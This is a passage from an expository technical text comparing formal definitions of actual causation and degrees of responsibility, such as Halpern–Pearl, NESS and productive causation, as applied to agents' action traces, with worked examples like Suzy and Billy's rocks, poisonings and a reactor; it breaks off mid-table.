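An agent could feasibly have brought about φ if some sequence of its own actions leads to φ, with every gate open and enough resources for each action. The agent may set each variable only once, so a sequence can't have more actions than the agent has variables under its control.

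A system with an emergency pause illustrates the difference. Suppose the system is under attack and pausing it takes approvals from three of five signers. Nobody approves, and the attacker causes a loss. An ordinary intervention can set "system paused" to true and prevent the loss, but no signer controls that variable. Each signer can add only one approval, so none could have prevented the loss alone. Any three could have prevented it together if they had the resources and the approval window was still open. After the window closed, all five together could not have prevented it.

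Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their test agrees with ordinary interventions on the agent's own variables when every action is free and every gate is open. Adding members to a group never removes an option, and neither does giving an agent more resources, as long as extra resources never close a gate. Deciding whether a feasible sequence of limited length exists is NP-complete, so checking a proposed sequence is quick, but finding one may take very long in large models. This suits an investigation in which one side must produce a concrete alternative and the other can verify it.

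The test concerns what an agent could do, whether or not the agent knows the actions would work. Suppose someone is locked in a room with a four-digit keypad and does not know the code. They can reach every key and press it with almost no effort, so a feasible sequence opens the door, and by this definition they could have got out. With one attempt, their best policy succeeds with probability 1/10,000, so their scope of agency over getting out is 0.0001. That figure is more sensible, but it depends on restricting the policies to those that use only what the person knows. If the state included the code and the policies could depend on it, Pmax would be 1.

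The same restriction matters for a car that cannot see behind a parked truck. If the MDP's states include the position of a hidden pedestrian, the safest policy can brake for someone the car has not detected. Pmin may then be lower than any real driver could achieve, and the scope of agency may exceed the control the car had.

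## When an action is an actual cause of an outcome

The but-for test gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and thereby prevents a backup from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where it stood. The usual judgement is that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw fails the test.

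In overdetermination, two or more events are each enough to produce the outcome, and none interrupts another. For example, two fires reach a house at the same moment, each big enough to burn it down. If either fire were absent, the other would still destroy the house, so neither passes the but-for test, and the destruction seems to have no cause.

Structural equations show the difference between the two cases. Every variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and ∨, ∧ and ¬ stand for "or", "and" and "not". ST and BT are Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH are their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS is the bottle shattering:

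SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH.

In the actual case, ST and BT are both 1. SH is then 1, which makes BH 0, and BS is 1 because of SH alone. Setting ST to 0, so that Suzy doesn't throw, gives SH = 0. Billy's rock then hits (BH = 1), and the bottle still shatters (BS = 1). The fires can be modeled with one equation, Y = X₁ ∨ X₂, with X₁ = X₂ = 1.

Without variables for the hits, the model's equation would be BS = ST ∨ BT, which has the same form as the equation for the fires. Suzy and Billy would then be interchangeable, and no definition based only on the equations could distinguish them.

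### Holding the actual facts fixed

Someone defending the judgement about Suzy would point out that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Keep that fact fixed, take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives. Halpern builds his 2015 definition, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, on this idea. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

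- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and an alternative setting x′ for X, such that φ does not happen when X is x′ and the variables in W keep their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The set W is called the witness. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes unnecessary events from a cause. Without AC3, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

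For Suzy's throw, the witness is BH, held at its actual value of 0. Setting ST to 0 then gives SH = 0 and therefore BS = 0, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw has no witness, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change that. The two throws together satisfy AC2, because the bottle survives if neither child throws. But they fail AC3, because Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 by itself, so Billy's throw is not part of a cause.

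In the fire example, the only possible witness for X₁ is X₂. If X₂ is held at its actual value of 1, the house burns whatever X₁ is, so X₁ = 1 is not a cause. By symmetry, neither is X₂ = 1. The house survives only if both are set to 0, so the cause is the pair. Halpern calls each fire "part of a cause" and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often such parts. If both fires had been needed to burn the house (Y = X₁ ∧ X₂), each would be a cause by itself.

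In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two together are a cause, but neither is a cause alone. If it takes 80, A alone is a cause and B is not even part of one, because A's share was enough to kill the fish and B's was not. Halpern notes that in the last case, the law would usually aim to hold B liable as a contributor too, but he leaves that to measures of responsibility and blame.

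The two earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, let the witness take values it never had. One could imagine the second fire away, so each fire counted as a cause by itself. This also made some strange things count as causes. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions, the 17 voters for the winner are causes of the victory and the 2 voters for the loser are not. But if there is also a third candidate, who receives no votes, the 2 become causes too. Under the modified definition they never do. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that holding variables at their actual values looks somewhat ad hoc at first, but defends it as a powerful idea. The definition is still used, for instance in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026).

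An action that fails the but-for test can also fail the modified definition. In the small car model, coasting fails both when U₂, the luck at the crosswalk, is 0.05. With luck that bad, every combination of speeds and actions ends in a hit, so the hit does not depend on coasting under any witness.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different remedy in 1985. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) translates the test into structural equations. A set of facts is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values the variables outside the set take. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if both happened and some set of other actual facts is sufficient for E = e with C =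 c but not without it. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes connects them.

Each fire now counts as a cause by itself, because X₁ = 1 is sufficient for the house to burn and the empty set is not. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause through the chain ST = 1, SH = 1, BS = 1. Billy's throw starts no such chain. His rock misses because Suzy's hit first, and her hit alone explains the miss.

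The plain test, however, counts too many things as causes. Suppose Suzy stays at home and Billy shatters the bottle. Because Suzy doesn't throw, her rock does not hit (SH = 0). This and Billy's throw are together sufficient for his rock to hit, but his throw alone is not. The chain continues to the shattering, so by this test Suzy's staying at home caused the bottle to shatter. Beckers calls this result unacceptable.

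He and Joost Vennekens had earlier added the counterfactual requirement that the alternative to a cause must not also be a NESS cause of the same outcome. Under this requirement, Suzy's not throwing does not count as a cause of the shattering, because throwing would have caused it too. But when Suzy does throw, the requirement wrongly rules out her throw as a cause, because not throwing would have led to the shattering through Billy's rock.

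Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition therefore counts C = c as a cause of the outcome if C = c is a NESS cause along some path p, and some alternative value of C would not have been a NESS cause along p or along any path made up only of variables in p. When Suzy throws, her throw is a NESS cause through SH. Not throwing would have been a NESS cause through SH and BH, and BH is not on the first path, so her throw counts as a cause. When she does not throw, the path runs through SH and BH. Throwing would have been a NESS cause through SH alone, which is on that path, so not throwing does not count as a cause.

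### The switch

Ned Hall, a philosopher, described a case that defeats both approaches. An engineer flips a switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives just as it would have otherwise. Most philosophers say that flipping the switch did not cause the arrival, because it only rerouted an outcome that was coming anyway. With F for the flip, R and L for the train taking the right or left track, and A for its arrival, the equations are

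R = F, L = ¬F, A = R ∨ L.

In the actual case, the switch is flipped (F = 1), the train takes the right track (R = 1) and not the left (L = 0), and it arrives (A = 1). The flip is not a cause under the but-for test, because the train arrives either way. But it is a cause under the modified definition, because if L is held at its actual value of 0 and F is set to 0, the train takes neither track and never arrives. Holding the backup at "did not happen" correctly reveals Suzy's contribution, but it also makes the flip look like a contribution.

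Comparing routes doesn't help either. The flip leads to the arrival through R, while not flipping would have led to it through L. The routes differ, so the flip is a cause under counterfactual NESS. The earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens gets the switch right and Suzy wrong because in both cases the alternative would also have led to the outcome.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, start from Hall's distinction between two ideas of causation. Dependence means that the effect would have changed if the cause had. Production means that the cause transmitted its influence to the effect through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the shattering although the shattering did not depend on it. Lee and Bareinboim require both, in a form that still lets Suzy through. X = x causes Y = y if there are an alternative value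 x′ and a setting of some witness variables that satisfy three conditions:

- **Dependence.** Changing X to x′ and the witnesses to their new values changes the outcome, and no smaller set of these variables could have changed it.
- **Production.** There is a path from X to Y on which every intermediate variable changes under this intervention and is itself a cause of Y = y by the same definition. If X acts on Y directly, this holds automatically.
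- **Asymmetry.** If X had been x′, then X = x′ would not have met the dependence and production conditions for the same outcome.

The rule for witnesses differs from Halpern's. A witness can take any value, including one it never had, but it must be a variable that would have kept its actual value if X had been x′.

Under this rule, flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival. The flip changes both R and L, so neither can be a witness. Without a witness, the train arrives whether or not the switch is flipped, so its arrival does not depend on the flip.

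The second fire can be a witness for the first because it burns independently. Setting both to 0 saves the house, but setting only one to 0 does not. The first fire acts on the house directly, so production holds. Asymmetry also holds, because adding a fire can never save the house, and so the first fire's absence would not have contributed to the house burning. Each fire is therefore a cause by itself.

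For Suzy's throw, the witness is Billy's throw, set to 0. With neither throw, the bottle survives and the hit by Suzy's rock changes from 1 to 0. The same reasoning shows that this hit is a cause of the shattering. Asymmetry holds because throwing a rock could not have saved a bottle that Billy was about to break. Billy's throw fails the production condition. Setting SH to 0 makes the outcome depend on his throw, but his influence has to pass through BH, which is 0 both in reality and after the intervention.

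When the tracks can be blocked, asymmetry is needed to rule out the flip as a cause. Suppose the train arrives if the track it takes is clear, and both tracks are clear. Whether the left track is clear does not depend on the switch, so it can be a witness. If the left track were blocked, leaving the switch unflipped would send the train left and stop it, so the flip passes dependence and production. But leaving the switch unflipped would also pass both conditions, with the right track blocked. Asymmetry therefore fails, and the flip is again not a cause.

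Adding the but-for test and the plain NESS test to Lee and Bareinboim's comparison gives these verdicts:

| Definition | Suzy's throw | One of two fires | Flipping the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual judgement | cause | cause | not a cause |
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | cause | only part of a cause | cause |
| NESS | cause | cause | cause |
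| Beckers and Vennekens | not a cause | cause | not a cause |
| Counterfactual NESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Productive causation | cause | cause | not a cause |

Lee and Bareinboim believe their definition is the first to get all three cases right using only a structural causal model. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther did at least part of this earlier. As Beckers (2026) recounts in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, several of their definitions already distinguished a form of preemption from the switch by structure alone.

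### How much the modeller decides

The new definition does not single out Suzy's throw as the cause if the model of the rock-throwing leaves out the hits. Suppose such a model also treats Billy's readiness as a fixed background fact. The bottle then shatters whether or not Suzy throws, so the equation is BS = ST ∨ ¬ST. This is the same equation as in the switch example with the tracks left out, and Suzy's throw is not a cause. Lee and Bareinboim argue that any definition on which switches are not causes must give this result, because nothing in the model distinguishes the two stories. If Billy's readiness is instead a variable B, the equation becomes BS = ST ∨ (B ∧ ¬ST), which is logically equivalent to ST ∨ B. This is the equation for the two fires, so Suzy's throw and Billy's readiness are both causes.

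Intermediate variables do not always help. In early preemption, the backup withdraws as soon as the first cause acts, as when Billy sees Suzy throw and doesn't throw his rock. Every variable that could serve as a witness then changes with Suzy's throw, so the definition gives the same result as for a switch. This result is hard to accept in the case of Jones, who poisoned Smith while Black stood ready to make Jones shoot Smith instead. The poisoning caused the death under the modified definition and counterfactual NESS, but not under productive causation, even though Smith died of poison.

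Lee and Bareinboim offer two ways to handle early preemption. The first borrows a legal doctrine under which a voluntary act breaks the causal chain, which lets us hold the backup agent's decision fixed. The second makes the outcome more specific. If the outcome is "Suzy's rock shattered the bottle" rather than "the bottle shattered", her throw is an ordinary but-for cause. Agents that respond to each other's actions raise further problems like early preemption.

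A file server shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Alice and Bob each send a file, Alice's arriving first:

| Server's rule | Outcome in the model | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first file | Alice's file is stored | Alice |
| Keep the last file | Bob's file is stored | Bob |
| Keep both | both files are stored | Alice and Bob |
| Any of these | some file is stored | Alice and Bob |

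Under the modified definition, the last row has only a joint cause, as with the fires. Otherwise, all the definitions that Lee and Bareinboim compare agree. They argue that the question being asked determines the right level of detail, since someone who asks why the bottle shattered wants to know why it did not stay whole. But redescribing the outcome as "the train arrived by the right-hand track" also makes flipping the switch a but-for cause of it. An investigator who wants a particular verdict may be able to get it this way, so it is safer to fix the description before running the test.

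The modified definition is no less sensitive to the choice of variables. Halpern shows that flipping the switch is not a cause if one variable records which track the train takes, or if two variables record whether each track is blocked. It is a cause if two variables record whether the train went left and whether it went right. He also distinguishes three mechanisms for a forest fire: lightning alone, a dropped match alone, and both together. Without variables for these mechanisms, the lightning and the match are only parts of a joint cause. With all three variables, the lightning and the match are each a cause. If the modeller adds only the variable "match without lightning", the lightning is a cause and the match is not part of one. Halpern regards this sensitivity as a feature, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. But the parties to a dispute over fault will care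 about different things, so they may choose different variables and reach different conclusions about the cause.

Halpern proved in 2016 that under an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the verdict on whether an event is a cause can alternate endlessly as variables are added to a model. This can happen even though no addition changes how the existing variables respond to one another. The modified definition rules this out for single events, because the witness that made an event a cause remains valid after any such addition. Lee and Bareinboim prove that their definition also avoids the alternation in Halpern's construction. It is an open question whether such additions can ever change its verdicts.

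People can judge two cases differently even when the equations are the same. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and added no poison. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which has the same form as the equation for the two fires. Under productive causation, the bodyguard caused the man's survival. Most people would say he didn't, because there was no poison to save the man from. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock deal with such cases by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring witnesses that require a situation less normal than what actually happened, such as holding the train off both tracks.

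Defining causation in terms of normality can also give counterintuitive results. Beckers compares a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot with a trainee surgeon who saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The two cases have the same equations, and it seems natural to say that each trainee caused the outcome. Under the later definitions of Andreas and Günther, the assassin's shot caused the death because the supervisor's readiness to kill violated a norm, but the surgeon's operation did not cause the survival because the supervisor's readiness to help was proper. Andreas and Günther once treated the difference between preemption and switches as structural and now explain it by norms. Beckers concludes that intuitions are poor evidence for a definition when their own defenders have revised them.

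That criticism also applies to the table of verdicts, since it scores definitions against the usual judgement on three stories. An investigation should therefore report a causal verdict together with the model that produced it. If adding a plausible variable to the model reverses the verdict, the log alone is not enough to establish who caused what.

### Control and aim without causation

Billy wanted to break the bottle and threw well, but he did not cause it to break. The scope of agency and the intention quotient cannot capture this. Suppose Suzy throws only one time in ten, and her rock always arrives first when she does. The bottle breaks with probability 0.1 if Billy keeps his rock and with certainty if he throws it, so his scope of agency is 0.9 and his intention quotient for throwing is 1. On the day in question Suzy throws, and Billy's throw is not a cause under any of the definitions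 above.

Suzy's throw, by contrast, caused the bottle to shatter even if Billy was certain to throw. In that case, the bottle would have broken whatever she did, so her scope is 0 and her quotient is undefined.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) treats control and causation as separate conditions. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Both children meet the control condition, which concerns the action rather than the outcome, and Billy fails only the causal condition. Beckers adds that an agent can be blameworthy for an outcome only if it is responsible for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness has no causal condition, and it would be 0.9 for Billy if he knew the odds and both choices were equally burdensome.

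Which approach to use depends on the decision. The 0.9 is useful for deciding whether to let Billy near bottles again, because Suzy usually won't be there first, but deciding who pays for this bottle requires knowing whose rock broke it.

### Computing the causes

Even with a complete model and a known context, finding causes can be slow. Showing that a single event is a cause under the modified definition requires a witness and an alternative value. Checking a proposed pair is quick, but the number of possible witnesses doubles with each added variable. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete. For joint causes, one must also show that no smaller set would do, which makes the problem complete for the somewhat harder class D₁ᴾ. The 2001 and 2005 versions are harder still because they add a condition that must hold for every subset of certain variables.

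Lee and Bareinboim's definition is applied recursively to each intermediate variable, and they show only that a computer can decide it with a reasonable amount of memory. The running time grows moderately with the size of the model if each variable has at most k direct causes and no causal path is longer than L steps. But the number of ancestors that may matter grows like kᴸ, which is 243 for k = 3 and L = 5. In their experiments, however, their program typically took less than a second on random models with 20 two-valued variables and at most three direct causes each. Their implementations of the older definitions exceeded the ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. Long traces are harder because each step can lengthen the causal paths.

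Some questions require every cause, not just a verdict on one suspect. Degrees of responsibility, for instance, depend on the full list. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give what they describe as the first procedure that provably finds all causes under the modified definition and nothing else. Earlier programs returned one smallest cause or gave no guarantee. The new procedure works backwards from the outcome not happening:

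1. It finds every combination of values that is compatible with the outcome's absence. For the bottle to survive, neither rock may hit.
2. It collects sets of variables on which to intervene, by starting from the outcome and repeatedly replacing a variable with its direct causes or leaving it in place. For the bottle, the sets that work are {SH, BH}, {ST, BH}, {SH, BT} and {ST, BT}.
3. It splits each set into a candidate cause and a witness in every possible way, and keeps the splits in which the witness has its actual value. BH was actually 0, as the bottle's survival requires, so it can be a witness, which leaves SH and ST as causes. BT was actually 1, so it cannot be.
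4. It deletes every candidate that contains a smaller one. The pairs disappear, and only Suzy's throw and her rock's hit remain.

In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables upstream of the outcome, because each variable can belong to the cause, to the witness or to neither. That is about 4.8 million checks for 14 variables and about 7 × 10²³ for 50. Woydt and colleagues reduce the work by testing small sets first and skipping any set that contains a known cause. They tested the procedure on random models of 3 to 15 two-valued variables. An agent's log can easily contain more events than that, so an investigator would have to merge steps or drop variables before using it, and either can change which actions count as causes.

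## Actual causes when agents respond to earlier actions

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition tests whether an action was a cause by changing it while holding other facts at their actual values. In a trace, some of those facts are later actions, which an agent chose after seeing what had happened. Changing an early action while holding a later one fixed can therefore describe a run that the agents' policies would not produce. For example, a driver may brake only because the car ahead brakes. If the test has the car ahead keep going but still has the driver brake, the driver in the test is following a different policy from the actual driver.

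### The bodyguard and the assassin

Halpern discusses such a case from Christopher Hitchcock. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which the antidote neutralises, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. The assassin only wants to make the bodyguard look good, and would not have added the poison if there had been no antidote.

Let D stand for the antidote, P for the poison and S for survival. The equations are

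P = D, S = D ∨ ¬P,

and in the actual case all three variables are 1. The antidote fails the but-for test: without it there is no poison, so the man survives anyway. But under the modified definition P can be a witness. If P stays at 1 and D changes to 0, the man drinks poison with no antidote and dies. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of his survival.

Halpern agrees that this is unreasonable, because the antidote only countered a danger that it had triggered. No version of the Halpern–Pearl definition avoids this result on its own, so he uses the ranking by normality to avoid it. A world where this assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote is less normal than the actual one, so it doesn't count.

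### Putting the agents' reasons into the model

Triantafyllou and colleagues instead add variables for what each agent knew when it acted. They use a decentralised partially observable MDP, in which several agents act at each step and each sees only part of the state. An agent's information state contains everything its policy uses, such as its latest observation and whatever it remembers. The state follows the same kind of equation as in a model with one agent. For agent i at step t, the causal model adds these, each with its own function f and noise U:

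- observations: Oₜ = f(Sₜ, U)
- information state: Iᵢₜ = f(Iᵢₜ₋₁, Aᵢₜ₋₁, Oᵢₜ, U)
- action: Aᵢₜ = f(Iᵢₜ, U)

Only actions can be causes or witnesses. The information states show whether an agent would still have faced the same decision after a change earlier in the trace.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use two new poisoning cases to show what goes wrong without this check. In one, an assassin has two chances to poison a man's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the man dies. Changing only the first action doesn't save the man, because the assassin then uses the second chance. The smallest change that does save him sets both actions to "no poison", so the but-for cause includes both poisoning the water at the first chance and leaving it alone at the second. It is odd to say that leaving the water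 alone helped to kill the man, since the assassin did so only because it was already poisoned, and in the alternative run the water would have been clean.

This leads to a requirement called **counterfactual eligibility**. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that point is the same in the alternative run as in the actual one.

In the other case, a man's bodyguard puts an antidote in either his water or his wine. The assassin sees which, and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the man dies. Changing the assassin's action would have saved the man, so that action is a cause. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is also a cause, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the man if the poison had stayed there. Yet the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the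 assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

Here the witness, the poison in the wine, is already a cause by itself. **Actual cause-witness minimality** rules this out. It requires that the cause and its witness combined contain no smaller set of actions that also forms a cause with its own witness. Ranking situations by normality doesn't help here. Given what the assassin wants and sees, a situation with both substances in the same drink is less normal than the actual one, and excluding that situation leaves the death with no cause.

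The but-for test always satisfies minimality but can violate eligibility. The modified definition can violate both.

### A definition that satisfies both properties

The definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose amounts to three steps:

1. Find a smallest set of actions, with a replacement value for each, that together would have prevented the outcome. A replacement can be the same as what the agent actually did.
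2. Run the model with these replacements and look at the acting agent's information state at each action in the set.
3. Actions whose information state is unchanged form the cause. Actions whose information state has changed form the witness.

In the water example, the smallest set contains both of the assassin's decisions. He makes the first in the same situation as before, so the poisoning is the cause, but he makes the second in a changed situation, so leaving the water alone is only a witness. In the two-drinks example, the assassin's action is enough on its own, so the smallest set doesn't include the bodyguard's.

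However, the definition doesn't solve the original coffee case, because it still counts the antidote as a cause of survival. The smallest set is the antidote and the poison, with the antidote removed and the poison kept. The bodyguard acts first, so his information state is unchanged and the antidote is a cause. The assassin would no longer see an antidote, so the assassin's information state changes and the poison is a witness.

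No adjustment based on these variables alone could fix this without also changing the verdict about the water. If N stands for "no poison in the coffee", then N = ¬D and S = D ∨ N. The man survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and there is no poison exactly when there is no antidote. The water case has the same form, since the man dies if the assassin uses the first chance or the second, and the assassin uses the second exactly when he has not used the first. In both cases, whoever acts second has seen the earlier action. Something further, such as a ranking by normality, is needed to say that the first poisoning caused the death but the antidote didn't cause the survival. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that their definition can be extended with such a ranking. Lee and Bareinboim's productive causation also treats the two cases alike, but counts neither action as a cause.

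### Responsibility and repeated attempts

In its basic form, an agent's degree of responsibility is the number of its actions in a cause, divided by the total number of actions in the cause and witness. If there are several causes, the highest value applies. The assassin with two chances has one action in the cause and one in the witness, so his degree is 1/2. If he would have given up after the first chance, no witness is needed and his degree is 1, so being ready to try again halves his responsibility.

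Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the agent's own witness actions from the denominator. If A is the cause, W the witness, m the number of the agent's actions in A and w the number in W, the agent's share is

m / (|A| + |W| − w).

Both assassins now have a share of 1. Other agents' actions in the witness still reduce an agent's share, as they do in the basic measure. An agent's overall degree is a weighted average of its shares over all causes and witnesses, rather than its highest share, so it reflects how many ways the agent could have changed the outcome.

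The weights are up to the investigator, and they can reverse a comparison. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example from a card game in which two partners fail to win. They list 19 combinations of a cause, replacement actions and a witness, which give these degrees:

| Method | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|
| Basic degree | 1 | 0.50 |
| New shares, each cause counted once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
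| New shares, every combination counted | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The first partner could have won the game by changing only the opening card, which gives the highest possible basic degree. The second partner's opening card counted as a cause only with a witness, but it did so in eight of the combinations.

### How often the definitions disagree

The game is a team version of Goofspiel. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N, and a shuffled deck with the same numbers supplies the prizes. In each round, the players reveal a prize, then each bid one card at the same time. The team with the higher total bid wins points equal to the prize.

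Triantafyllou and colleagues treated one team of two as the agents and the other as part of the environment. The agents followed fixed rules: one matched the prize whenever possible, and the other chose between its highest and lowest card depending on the prize. The opponents chose partly at random. An agent's information state consisted of its hand, the current prize and whether its team was ahead. For each N from 4 to 8, they used 50 games that the agents lost or drew. A program searched through the agents' alternative plays and kept only causes and witnesses with at most four actions combined. It replayed each game with the same random noise using a Gumbel-max model, one of several ways to represent that noise.

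With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions in a game. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the modified definition wrongly placed two or more of these actions in a cause in at least half of the games, and the but-for test wrongly placed three or more. The modified definition also produced at least four causes that violated minimality in most games, although most games had 13 or more causes in total.

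Correcting these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. In the game most affected for each method, the changes for the two agents added up to between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. The total can exceed 100% because it covers both agents, and these figures are maximums, not typical changes. The basic degree was the method most sensitive to eligibility violations and least sensitive to minimality violations. Correcting minimality violations changed it in only one of the 250 games.

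The experiment measures how often the older definitions violate properties that Triantafyllou and colleagues chose themselves. It doesn't test whether people would agree with the corrected verdicts. The simulation also gave the program the policies and the noise, which an investigator would rarely have in full. Exhaustive search also becomes slow as games get longer.

### Causes in logs of interacting programs

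When the agents are computer programs, an investigator may have their code. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) uses the code and a log to explain security failures. Each program is a list of numbered lines. A line computes something, sends or receives a message, or checks a condition and stops the program if the condition is false. The log records which lines ran and which message reached which program. The outcome must be the violation of a safety property, a rule that stays broken once it is broken, such as "only the owner ever gains access to the account".

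The search for a cause has two phases:

1. Cut the log down to the shortest opening part that is sufficient for the violation. This may shorten each program's record by a different amount, but it keeps the matches between sent and received messages.
2. Replace lines in this part with dummy steps that do nothing except return an arbitrary value. Keep a smallest set of real lines for which the violation occurs whatever the dummy steps return.

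Suppose a program sets x to 1, y to 2 and z to 3, then sends x, and a rule forbids sending the number 1. The first phase keeps all four lines, because they come before the violation or produce it. The second phase keeps only the lines that set x and send it.

In Datta and colleagues' main example, a user wants to log in to a server and receives what looks like the server's encryption key. The user asks three notaries whether the key is genuine and accepts the majority answer. An attacker has substituted a different key, and all three notaries wrongly confirm it. The user encrypts the password with this key, and the attacker reads the password and logs in to the account.

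Two false confirmations would have been enough, so the method finds three causes, each containing the attacker, the user, the server and a different pair of notaries. The remaining notary only had to send some answer so that the user's program could continue. If the user had required all three notaries to agree, there would be one cause containing all three notaries.

The user appears in every cause despite following the protocol exactly, because the attack needed the password. Another user, who broke the protocol by sending the server an extra message, appears in none. Datta and colleagues compare this second user to the pilot in the film *Flight*, who drinks and takes cocaine before flying. The plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff failed to replace a part, so the pilot broke the rules without causing the dive.

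To assign blame, Datta and colleagues need to know what each program should have done. They first check that these prescribed programs could not together have produced the violation. They then remove from the cause any program that followed its prescription and any whose deviation was harmless. For instance, the server should not have answered the extra message, but its answer had nothing to do with the break-in.

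Datta and colleagues' method lets later programs react to changes. Suppose the assassin's program reads where the antidote went and poisons the other drink. If the bodyguard's choice is replaced with an arbitrary one, the man still dies, because the assassin's program runs again on the new value. The choice of water would therefore not be part of the cause. But they worked out the details only for programs without branches or loops, and most software agents have both.

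### The action that achieved the effect

An investigator may instead know how the environment works but not why the agents acted as they did. The situation calculus, a logic of action and change, describes a trace as a history of actions, with rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) builds on an account by Khan and Yves Lespérance. In that account, the primary cause of an effect is the action that made it true, provided no later action made it false again. Earlier actions are indirect causes if they made the primary cause possible or supplied a condition it needed.

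This works well for many histories, but it can count too many actions as causes. Suppose a power plant's cooling system fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being down. The repair is an indirect cause, because the system could not have failed again while it was still down. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because without it there would have been nothing to repair. Yet the second failure would have left the system down even if neither the first failure nor the repair had happened.

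The account also covers only effects that were false at the start and became true. The man with the poisoned coffee was alive throughout, so no action achieved his survival. The antidote therefore doesn't count as a cause, but only because his survival is outside the account's scope.

Earlier versions allowed only one action at a time, but *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2025) allows simultaneous moves. In its rock-throwing example, Suzy's stones are small and she must throw two to break the bottle, whereas Billy needs only one. Suzy throws once, then later both throw at once and the bottle breaks. The method replaces each unnecessary move with waiting and finds two chains of causes. One consists of Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and the other consists of Billy picking up a stone and throwing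 it. If Suzy's second throw comes before Billy's, no chain contains Billy's throw.

Karimian and colleagues argue that structural equations usually leave out the order of events and treat the events as independent. Many small textbook models do this, but the equations of Triantafyllou and colleagues include both time steps and how actions depend on earlier events.

### Effects that build up over time

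Temperature, speed and distance keep changing between actions, so an effect may begin when no action is occurring. Khan and colleagues therefore identify the conditions that governed the change when the effect began, and then the action that put those conditions in place.

In their example, a reactor core starts at −50 degrees. A burst pipe alone heats it by 35 degrees per second, failed cooling alone by 55, and both together by 100. The question is what caused the core to reach 1,000 degrees in this history:

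| Second | Action | Core temperature | Heating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | pipe bursts | −50 | 35 per second |
| 15 | cooling fails | 300 | 100 per second |
| 20 | staff measure radiation | 800 | 100 per second |
| 26 | staff fix the pipe | 1,400 | 55 per second |

The temperature reaches 1,000 at second 22, when a pipe has burst and the cooling has failed. The cooling failure is the primary cause because it completed this combination of conditions. The radiation measurement was the last action before second 22, but it had no effect on the heating.

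Without the cooling failure, the core would have been at only 685 degrees at second 26, so the failure passes the but-for test. The burst pipe passes it too, since failed cooling alone would have brought the core to 555 degrees by then. The result therefore depended on both events, and the cooling failure is the primary cause because it came second. Khan and colleagues leave indirect causes of gradual effects to future work, so calling the cooling failure "primary" does not imply that it mattered more than the burst pipe.

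Gradual change also allows a form of preemption in which the backup comes before the cause. Suppose nobody had fixed the pipe and we ask about second 40. Without the cooling failure, the burst pipe would have heated the core to 1,000 degrees by second 35. Khan and colleagues therefore extend the but-for test by replacing the primary cause with an action that does nothing, then doing the same to each new primary cause until none is left. They prove that the effect then disappears or the remaining history becomes impossible, unless one of the relevant conditions already held at the start.

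They acknowledge that this theorem doesn't show their definition to be correct. A definition that always named the last action in the history would pass the same test.

### What each method assumes about policies

The methods differ in what they do with later actions after changing an earlier one, and so in what an investigator has to know:

| Method | Suitable traces | Later actions | What the investigator must know |
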